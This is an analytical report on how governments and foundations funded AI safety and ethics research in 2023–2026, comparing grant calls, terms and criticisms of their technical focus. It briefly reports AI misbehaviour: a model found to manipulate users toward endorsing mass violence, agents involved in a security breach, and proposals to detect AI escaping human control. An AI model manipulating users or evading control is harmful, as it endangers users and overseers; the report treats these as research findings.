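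Under the counting rule used for the safety awards, the Glasgow project is evaluation, although letting outsiders audit a system gives them some power over it. The Queen Mary project is probably evaluation too, and the Northumbria project is about people and institutions. So most of the call's biggest grants went to assessing AI systems, even though it openly invited work on labour rights and social justice. AISI's preferences can't explain that, because AISI didn't run the call.

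UKRI gave two smaller grants to social scientists. One was £750,000 for research on how to include public voices in decisions about AI. The other was £650,000 for The Productivity Institute to study which incentives and regulations would lead firms to adopt AI responsibly.

By 2026 the grants on offer were much smaller. In January RAI UK divided close to £200,000 among 11 projects, about £18,000 each. One examines AI's effect on the gender pay gap and another develops frameworks for governing AI at national level, so political and distributive questions were still eligible. But the four priorities were now sustainability, the costs and benefits of deployment, skills, and engineering, in line with the government's AI plans. Law and governance, one of three main themes in 2023, was no longer a priority.

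### Foundations that paid for questions of power

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit known for its work on extreme risks, offered up to $4 million through its call *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which had deadlines in July and October 2024. Suggested topics included AI under public control, legal action against abuses of power in the AI sector, and ways to redistribute income beyond taxation. Most of these topics would have been ineligible for Schmidt Sciences' safety grants.

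Academics could apply for $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years. The institute warned that it was unlikely to fund proposals that dismissed the rapid growth in AI's abilities or the need to make advanced AI safe. A scholar who thinks AI companies owe much of their power to exaggerated claims would have been a poor fit.

The Future of Life Institute funded 13 projects, many of them outside universities. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is investigating how AI developers gain political influence, and the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup are tracking the developers' lobbying and campaign contributions. Two policy institutes are working out when national security should affect antitrust decisions about AI companies. Some of the money went to technical work at Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, which is simulating social settings to test defences against manipulation by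 AI.

The same funder had offered much smaller grants earlier that year. *Realising Aspirational Futures* (Jones, 2024) announced one-time grants of $15,000 for designs of global institutions to govern advanced AI, and for papers on how AI would affect poverty, health, energy and climate goals.

The largest commitment came in October 2025, when ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. The money is for work on democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The total is roughly ten times AISI's funds of £36 million or so, but the two sums are not comparable. The foundations make many of these grants separately, through their own programmes, and may have planned some of them already. The subjects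 also cover far more than academic research.

The shared fund's first grants came to $8 million for 12 organisations, with another $10 million set aside for an open call, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. None of the named recipients is a university. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, for policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and TechEquity, which campaigns for the technology industry to spread prosperity more widely. The other $3 million is for a project led by the research group Data & Society on how communities can have a say in AI, starting with meetings in public libraries.

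Academics had little to gain from the open call either. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years but excludes projects that are mainly research and don't advance "community leadership and action". A union studying workplace surveillance in order to challenge it could apply, but a philosopher asking when that surveillance is legitimate could do so only if the work was part of a community's campaign. Unlike AISI, Humanity AI aims to pay grants at the start where feasible. Applications closed on 21 October 2026 (Humanity AI, 2026), so these grants can't explain anything academics had published by then.

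The Mellon Foundation, a member of the coalition, made an offer that suits academics much better. Its *2026 Higher Learning Program Open Call for Concepts* (2025) commits $10 million to projects on either AI or the idea of normality. Only humanities scholars at American colleges and universities can lead them. The foundation asks, among other things, how AI might worsen inequality, and welcomes recommendations on how to regulate AI. Grants of $250,000 to $500,000 can last four years, long enough to write a book. They were due to start by December 2026, and each institution could submit only three concepts across both themes.

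### Money for economists

Distributive research did best with funders when it took the form of labour economics. In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences awarded more than $3 million to 19 studies in its AI at Work programme, chosen from more than 300 applicants. The success rate was about 6%, slightly lower than for AISI's grants, so many researchers wanted to study AI and jobs.

Simon Quach at the University of Southern California is using bank and credit card data to see how Uber and Lyft drivers' earnings change when Waymo's driverless cars compete with them. Mitchell Hoffman at UC Santa Barbara is comparing AI's effects on the pay of disabled and non-disabled food delivery workers. Johanna Barop, a doctoral student at Oxford, is studying whether firms use AI more fairly and productively when workers take part in the decision. Her project is close to a political question because it is partly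 about who should have a say. Several other projects are mainly about productivity, including one on whether customised AI tools help employees of East African banks.

Schmidt Sciences made worker displacement one of its two priorities for the next round, so its interest in distribution was growing outside its safety call. The Sloan Foundation (2025), another American philanthropy, made a single award of $1,635,867 to Carnegie Mellon University to study how AI adoption affects the labour market. That was more than half the combined value of the 19 AI at Work grants.

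Coefficient Giving moved in the same direction in June 2026 with *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, which offered $10 million to $30 million for work on effects that would be dramatic but not catastrophic. Its governance call, by contrast, required a connection to catastrophe. The funder worried that AI could close off the usual routes out of poverty, for example by automating the call centres and software outsourcing that poorer countries sell abroad. It added that even explosive economic growth might not reach the poor.

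Its suggested projects included a study of how poorer countries could raise revenue if AI reduces the wages they now tax, and the legal and political design of an international body to bring AI's benefits to the global poor. Both concern distribution, and the second is also political. Universities could apply, but Coefficient Giving preferred funding people and new organisations over academic papers with a fixed plan, and was "very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact". An economist advising a finance ministry on taxes would meet that test much more easily than a philosopher working on what rich countries owe to poor ones.

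International AI governance also had a new source of funding by then. Astralis Foundation and its partner Macroscopic Ventures invited researchers and organisers to say how middle powers can gain influence over AI and use that influence to make the technology safer. The funders were thus asking about who has power, but for the sake of safety. They planned for most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million.

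### How the terms compare

| Programme | Money offered or awarded | Size of grant | Maximum length | Openness to academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAI UK keystone projects | £10.5m | £2m–£3.5m | 47 months | British teams from mixed disciplines |
| Future of Life Institute, power | Up to $4m | $100,000–$500,000 | 3 years | Any discipline |
| AI at Work, first awards | Over $3m | Up to $200,000 | About 2 years | Mostly economists |
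| Mellon, AI and normality | $10m | $250,000–$500,000 | 4 years | American humanities scholars |
| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing | $10m–$30m | Under $100,000 to $10m | Usually 2 years | Yes, if the work has a clear practical effect |
| Humanity AI open call | $10m | $75,000–$1m | 3 years | Not for work that is mainly research |

These grants were not generally shorter than the safety grants, nor were they always smaller. RAI UK and Mellon offered longer terms than either the Alignment Project or Schmidt Sciences' 2026 safety call. Someone with a political or distributive project was more likely to have trouble with the conditions on who could apply and what the work had to achieve than with the length or size of the grant.

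The money also came from many separate sources, so it mattered where a researcher worked. In early 2026, a British legal scholar could not apply to Mellon, and RAI UK's latest awards averaged £18,000. Open funding from the research councils would have been the best remaining option. A historian at an American university could apply to Mellon, and a labour economist almost anywhere could apply to AI at Work.

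In 2024 the main new sources in the table were RAI UK and the Future of Life Institute, and most of the rest arrived in late 2025 or 2026. This money therefore can't have been responsible for much of the growth in ethics papers up to 2025. Funders as a group offered considerably more for work on power and distribution in 2026 than in 2024, though not mainly through AI safety programmes or for purely academic work.

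### Canada added social scientists later

Canada's government ran its safety grants through CIFAR, under the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The programme's directors said at the start that it would focus on known and emerging risks before any longer-term threat to humanity's survival, and would not fund research on AI's environmental impact (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

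| Announced | Grants | Sum | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | C$1m | Mostly technical |
| November 2025 | 2 | C$1.4m | Dialect bias; AI-generated evidence in court |
| February 2026 | 4 | C$660,000 for one year | Alignment |
| March 2026 | 8 | Over C$1m | Social sciences and humanities |

*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten projects, including automated attacks on language models and a safety system for chemistry laboratories run by AI. Yoshua Bengio won one of the grants for work on a guardrail for AI agents. Schmidt Sciences and the Alignment Project also funded him or his organisation for work on similar subjects. Two larger grants of C$700,000 each then went to teams, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. One was for research on dialect bias, which shows that a government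 safety programme could still pay for research on discrimination after AISI had given it up.

In February 2026, CIFAR announced four more projects as Canada's part of the Alignment Project (CIFAR, 2026). Judging by their descriptions, all four are technical, and they draw on game theory, statistics and physics. Two are at the Alberta institute Amii. According to Amii (2026), Linglong Kong is testing whether continual retraining can stop a deployed model from drifting into unwanted behavior, and Bei Jiang is using the statistics of rare events to estimate how often a language model will fail in ways that ordinary tests miss.

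For the last round, CIFAR reversed the usual arrangement and required a social scientist or humanities scholar to lead each project. *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) covers how power relations between industry, government and the public affect oversight of AI, how to distribute AI's benefits equally, and how to deal with global inequality. It also includes the history of "safety" as an idea, so a critic of the field could apply. Grants were up to C$70,000 a year for two years. Winners had to report after the first year and at the end, but had no monthly milestones like AISI's.

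CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects and funded eight. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes two that are clearly political. One team is designing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI themselves, based partly on the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace. The other is using economic theory to let communities steer a model's behaviour through votes that record how strongly people feel.

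But four of the eight are experiments on how people respond to AI. For instance, Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto are testing whether voters are easier to persuade when they talk to the same chatbot repeatedly. CIFAR had emphasised interpretive and humanistic research, but many of the winners proposed to take measurements.

None of the eight has distribution as its main subject. The same was true of the awards AISI and ARIA made after asking about distribution, so the wording of a call can't fully explain this. Economists may have found better offers elsewhere, since an AI at Work grant was worth more than a CIFAR one and came from a panel of leading labour economists. Reviewers for safety programmes may also not see wages as a safety problem, even when the call mentions them.

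Canada added political research to its technical safety programme without taking the technical part away. AISI went in the opposite order, starting with its broadest call. The political part of Canada's programme remained small. The March 2026 round was about a quarter of the money in the table, and only two of its eight projects were political.

### A technical programme in the United States

NSF began funding safety research before the Bletchley summit, through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. NSF said it planned to spend $20 million in two rounds, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of that. Universities could get up to $800,000 for three years or $1.5 million for four, which were better terms than AISI later offered most academics.

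NSF's call was even more strictly technical than AISI's. Each team had to define safety for a particular system, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and provide evidence by experiment or proof. Like Dalrymple, NSF doubted that a fixed set of test questions was enough, but it would accept tests that researchers generated systematically from realistic and suitably pessimistic scenarios. It excluded work on protecting systems against attackers, a popular subject in AI safety.

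All 11 projects in the first round were technical. According to NSF, they include work on how to monitor robots, keep power systems safe during rare events, and stress-test driverless-car software. Only one summary mentions discrimination, as something better safety checks might help prevent. Two or three projects are mainly about testing, so this programme favoured technical research, but not evaluation in particular.

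### Topics removed by order

In 2025 the US government intervened much more directly in research topics. On 18 April NSF announced that it had terminated awards that did not match its priorities, including awards on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. The announcement did not single out AI, but a project on racial bias in face recognition or on AI-written propaganda could fall into one of those categories. NSF still funded AI research that year, announcing $100 million for five AI research institutes and a central hub, covering subjects such as drug development and mental health. It said the investment was in line with the White House's AI Action Plan.

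Universities, companies and non-profits worked with the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, through a consortium under a standard agreement. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in *Wired* that a revised agreement no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and instead included a request to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The earlier version had encouraged work on detecting discrimination by AI models.

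NSF announced its own policy, while the change in the consortium is known from Knight's account of the agreement. Removing fairness from the agreement's list of skills did not forbid members to study it. Such agreements don't give partners federal money, so a university team could continue fairness research with other funds, though it could no longer expect the institute to use the results.

A researcher whose grant ends early may have to dismiss staff and abandon a half-finished study, whereas one who ignores a call for applications on a particular topic loses only the chance of extra money. Terminations can also affect open funding.

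Grant terminations can also influence people who never lose a grant. Suppose a grant pays $200,000 a year for three years, but applicants think there is a one in four chance that the government will end it after the first year. Its expected value falls from $600,000 to $500,000. The risk of having to stop with two thirds of the work undone is a much stronger reason to choose a safer subject than the modest drop in expected value, since biomedical researchers didn't readily change topic for premiums of about that size.

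The American cuts, like AISI's change of remit, targeted subjects rather than methods. They make the effect of the safety grants harder to measure. If American researchers publish less on AI fairness after 2025, the decline will look like displacement by safety research even if the terminations caused all of it. Comparing them with Canadian researchers, who had new safety grants but not these cuts, would help separate the two effects. The terminations cannot explain why the number of papers on bias levelled off in 2024, because that happened before them.

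## What researchers, critics and funders say

Interviewers have asked AI researchers mostly about their methods, careers and fears, and much less about whether a particular grant changed their work.

### Who has answered, and who hasn't

The newest evidence is *Studying People to Study AI*, a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, with longer interviews of 17 of them. It examines why so few researchers in the field collect data from people, for example through experiments or fieldwork. Respondents rated how much various barriers had held back such research, from 0 (not at all) to 4. Lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3) had the highest average ratings.

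Sociotechnical researchers rated money as a problem at 2.2 and technical researchers at 2.1, and the differences between disciplines were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the charge that funders underfunded sociotechnical researchers in particular, since you would then expect them to complain more about money than technical researchers. It is weak because the question was only about money for studying people, which technical researchers may find just as hard to get.

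One technical researcher had a fully developed plan for a neuroscience study of people using AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but couldn't carry it out after losing a major grant. A sociotechnical researcher said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, and described a colleague who ran large studies with human subjects and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where "you can spend a few months and get a good result". Researchers may therefore drift toward evaluation because it is quick and cheap, regardless of what funders ask for.

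Two interviewees spoke more directly about funding. One, who works on governance, said "the safety groups have money and presence". The other, who reviews grant applications, saw promising movement toward sociotechnical research. The paper argues that funding calls on technical topics discourage other proposals "before they are written", and gives AISI's Alignment Project as an example. This is plausible, but no interviewee it quotes describes deciding not to apply.

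The researchers recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, so they would have missed most people who had left the field. Over 90% of respondents were in North America or Europe. Only ten respondents worked mainly on normative questions, and they were the group most likely to include political philosophers. The interviewees were volunteers who probably already liked research with human subjects.

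Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined the AI safety community's web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Shazeda Ahmed said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that her team began with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried that dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt. The team concluded that shared ideas, training and donations had produced a community that sustains itself. A funder can thus steer people without a call for proposals, by paying for the student groups and fellowships that introduce them to the subject.

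The study began in 2022, before any of the new programmes, and by design it left AI ethics and other neighbouring communities largely unexplored. So it can't show whether anyone moved from ethics to safety. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them shared the movement's beliefs.

Some of Shazeda Ahmed's claims about money go further than the evidence. She told Overthink that safety philanthropies had "spun up National Science Foundation grant money" in pools of about $20 million. She presumably meant NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, but Open Philanthropy paid only a quarter of its cost. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most tasks) as a route to utopia was getting "far more funding than work on mitigating the everyday social harms", but she gave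 no figures. The comparison depends heavily on whether it includes what AI companies spend on building such systems, which is not safety funding.

Other surveys reached people closer to the funders. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about how a catastrophe might happen, which research would do most to prevent one, and what mistakes the community had made. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a forum post about the interviews, objected that the vast majority of interviewees seemed to work for AI companies, Open Philanthropy, or its close allies and grantees. People in those jobs know the field well but have reasons not to criticise whoever pays them.

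*Expert Survey* (2025) was meant to guide funders. It asked specialists which technical challenges, if solved, would most reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. If faulty benefits software cost each wrongly refused applicant $5,000, it would have to harm two million people to reach the economic threshold. The survey can help funders choose among technical topics, but it can't show whether experts would rank those topics above non-technical ones.

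None of these studies specifically looked for people whom AISI, ARIA or Schmidt Sciences had turned down, though they would be among the most useful sources.

### Safety as a property of models

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made the best-known criticism before AISI existed. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they called the technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions" and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's dangers. Britain had just put £100 million into an AI taskforce. Lazar and Nelson noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

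A benefits office's model could pass every accuracy test and explain its reasons faithfully, and a refused applicant might still have nobody to appeal to. A technical definition that treats safety as a property of the model would miss this problem. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the aim of the sociotechnical approach as placing technical risks in the context of the larger systems around them, which would still require technical work.

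*What Is AI Safety?* distinguishes two ways researchers narrow the field. Some restrict it to catastrophes from future systems, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which rules out many methods. Coefficient Giving's governance call imposed the first restriction, and Schmidt Sciences' recent calls imposed the second. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh answer part of the criticism by showing that peer-reviewed safety research covers many risks besides human extinction. Their finding doesn't address the restriction on methods, since researchers could still be studying nearly all of those risks with algorithms.

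Supporters of the funders' priorities reply that governments can't make rules for things they can't measure. The AI Security Institute describes its work as "Rigorous AI research to enable advanced AI governance". The argument is convincing for some rules, since a government that wants to restrict models capable of serious cyber-attacks needs a way to identify them. But governments can give people a right of appeal, or require officials to make the final decision on housing, without a benchmark.

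A governance specialist interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". Several interviewees wanted evidence of how AI affects people, which tests of a model alone can't provide. The case for funding measurement therefore applies to expensive human studies as much as to benchmarks.

The funders also say that technical safety had too little money. Michael Belinsky, head of the safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, called the science "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government". Stu Feldman, the president of Schmidt Sciences, described the programme as "a movement to energize the scientific community into action", which suggests he hoped to change what scientists worked on. In Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said alignment was progressing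 too slowly compared with AI development.

All three men work for organisations that hand out this money, but they have a reasonable case. Estimated safety spending before 2020 was tiny compared with what governments spent on AI. Even Ahmed, on Overthink, called watermarking, which marks text as AI-written, a valuable technical fix. She objected to the grand story of saving humanity that comes with such work. She also wanted leading safety researchers to say how much money and time, and which careers, society would lose if they were wrong.

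The texts of several funding calls show that their technical definitions exclude political proposals. Whether a safety fund should pay for political research is a separate question, which depends on what safety research is for. Separate funds for separate problems would be a reasonable compromise, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against having one group handle fairness and another alignment. Nobody may then work on problems that involve both. Researchers could test this objection by looking for good proposals that each kind of funder rejected as belonging to the other.

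### Social scientists in an engineering project

Another complaint is that funders bring in social scientists to serve a design that engineers have already chosen, and ARIA's sociotechnical call is the obvious example. Some people who favour such collaboration share the worry. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues support more public deliberation about AI but warn against "democracy washing", which in practice would mean consulting the public and then ignoring the answer. They developed their proposals from discussions between people with different approaches to AI, most of them at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley.

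To avoid this, Curtis and colleagues want researchers to work out what a good deliberative process should achieve, test processes against that standard and publish the results in a form officials can use. Most importantly, they say, the processes should have "real power and control over AI governance decisions". They also say that formal methods for combining preferences can't settle who gets a say or how to measure what people want.

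The reply is that working inside a technical programme gives social scientists influence over real systems. A lawyer may change what a controller does by helping to write its safety specification, but most developers would never read an article by that lawyer. Aviv Ovadya, a co-author of the agenda, evidently thought the programme worth joining, since he later won one of ARIA's sociotechnical grants.

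Social scientists' influence through a programme's design lasts only as long as that design. ARIA cancelled the £18 million award whose recipient was supposed to adopt some of the social scientists' rules. The best evidence that social scientists have influence would be a specification or deployment decision that engineers changed on their advice. Such evidence could still appear, because ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027.

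Researchers can also use a technical project for their own purposes. *Studying People to Study AI* quotes a doctoral student who planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. The student was under pressure from a supervisor rather than a funder, but someone with a technical grant could do the same.

More evidence could show how much influence social scientists have in such programmes, but it wouldn't fully resolve the dispute. Some critics want scholars to be free to ask whether anyone should build a system at all, and a scholar who has a lot of influence over how a system works may have none over whether it is built.

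### Company money

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the technology companies a government might regulate also control data that scientists need, and have long been a major source of research funding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier findings that most academic computer scientists had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. It also reports that five of the 17 people who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed business affiliations.

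Gnewuch and Ruas found that AI papers funded by these companies were cited more often, but that their own references were more insular and more biased toward recent work. Company money may change how people do research, or companies may fund people who already work that way, so the findings don't show that a company's grant changed anyone's research question.

The dispute extended to AISI when the Alignment Project launched. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* warned that heavy reliance on corporate partners "raises further questions about independence". After OpenAI and Microsoft joined, Capacity reported on concerns about depending on foreign technology companies and included Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo. Boost has a commercial interest, since Civo competes with Microsoft and Amazon. Neither article identified a project that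 AISI had chosen or rejected to please a company.

In its defence, AISI says that a separate panel reviewed the full proposals and that the money came from many sources. OpenAI says its contribution did not influence the selection process. According to Computer Weekly, the company's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, wanted "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

This is a good answer to the charge that companies picked the winners, but only a partial answer to the broader charge that they shaped the research. A panel can judge proposals fairly even when the research questions suit the companies. Companies want to be able to control their own systems, so they had no need to pressure anyone to make alignment the subject. The public would benefit from controllable AI too, so the companies' interest in alignment doesn't make it a bad subject.

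Panels also don't address dependence on access to company models. In October 2026 the British government committed £100 million to an AI biosecurity laboratory. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the two companies will add up to £200 million in credits and model access instead of cash. At face value, that is up to twice the government's contribution. A laboratory can spend credits only with the company that issued them, and staff who need that company's models next year may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it.

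Grantees sometimes also hold roles at AI companies. OpenAI supplied model access for the first safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, and one of the recipients, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board. Such overlap makes a fully independent programme hard to organise, but it is not evidence of favouritism, because the field is small and Kolter is a prominent researcher in it.

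*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes using public information to detect AI systems escaping human control. It recommends funding this work with philanthropic rather than company money, because whoever monitors the companies shouldn't depend on them. It asks for about $50 million over the first two or three years. But it also warns that philanthropists are not democratically accountable and can withdraw support faster than elections change a government.

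Philanthropic money may not be wholly separate from the companies either. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two stock market listings. Even so, Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, investigated a security breach by OpenAI's AI agents.

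Much of this dispute is about facts that funders could publish. For example, the Alignment Project's rules allowed coalition members to score applications by their own criteria. AISI could disclose whether any company did so and whether its scores changed the result.

### A few funders with similar views

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace how a small group of donors came to pay for much of the work on extreme risks. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million by 2023, money whose importance they call "difficult to overstate". They see a danger in relying on a few rich people, as Bankman-Fried's grantees discovered. They also suggest that friendships between funders and AI companies may make it harder to fund work the companies would see as hostile. Their chapter is a history based on published sources, and they call for interviews as a next step.

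AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives a similar figure, $336 million, as evidence that stories about superintelligence affect where money goes. But Open Philanthropy's programme began in 2016, so the total comes to roughly $40 million a year, about a twentieth of what NSF spent on AI in 2023. A funder can provide much of the money for work on extreme risks while providing only a small share of all AI research funding. The figure also doesn't show that any of the money would otherwise have gone to work on everyday harms.

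Some critics think the influence extends to what academics can publish. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the editors of a journal issue that included Ahmed's study. The editors believe "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" constrain what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Silva's count includes papers on participation and power, so the constraint is not total, but the count can't show whether caution kept researchers from writing others.

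Funders disagree with one another, sometimes bitterly. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some people in the field thought the grant had sped up dangerous research. Others replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Campos and Schiff's chapter also lists Dalrymple's approach among ideas that no more than a few dozen people were pursuing. ARIA funded his search for proofs of safety while Open Philanthropy was funding benchmarks.

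The funders do differ, but mostly over how to prevent a catastrophe. They can disagree about whether testing or proof is the better method and still all decline to pay for a study of wages. These differences matter less for questions of power and distribution if the funders leave out the same subjects, as several of the safety calls did.

The other reply, that universities have other income, is strongest for established academics, because a professor with a permanent salary can ignore every call for safety proposals. But many safety researchers don't work in universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how those worried about extinction built their own intellectual ecosystem. A small non-profit that depends on grants has much less freedom to disagree with its main funder. If a few philanthropists have narrowed the field, the effect was probably larger among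 these non-profits than in academic departments.

### Too much measurement

Some safety researchers make nearly the opposite complaint, that funders spend too much on finding out whether AI is dangerous and too little on making it safe. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* attributed 68% of Open Philanthropy's 2024 technical safety grants to evaluation. It also divides the grants into "direct" work on safer systems and "investment" that might be useful later, and finds that most of the money went to investment. The author fears that evaluations will show exactly when frightening systems appear but won't stop anyone from building them or make anyone act once they exist.

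The grant totals don't show whether this is right. The author classed evaluation as investment from the start, along with forecasting and training new researchers, so the division depends on the assumption that testing doesn't directly improve safety. Checking that would require following individual tests to see whether anyone acted on the results.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes one case in which a measurement led to a safer model. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request made directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is a single example from a funder that supports FAR.AI, and the improvement depended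 on Google's willingness to respond.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, used the example to argue for paying outside experts to help regulators test models. The EU AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers over the most advanced AI in August 2026, but it and its British and American counterparts were small teams that needed outside help. The charity also saw a problem with the tests themselves. The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers don't record the conditions, so a regulator can't easily compare results. It made five grants:

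| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office's consortium |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Further manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and publicity to defend British safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of comparable test results |

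About two thirds of the money went to evaluation. The case for funding it is strongest where a regulator has the power to act on a bad result, which addresses the fear that nobody will act, and weaker where testing is voluntary, as it was for AISI.

The other third went to organisations working on policy and coordination. Founders Pledge reasoned that evaluation capacity is "worthless if the institutions that use it get dismantled", and thought political support for AISI had weakened. It paid for a campaign to protect the institutions, but not for research on how much power they should have or whom they should answer to.
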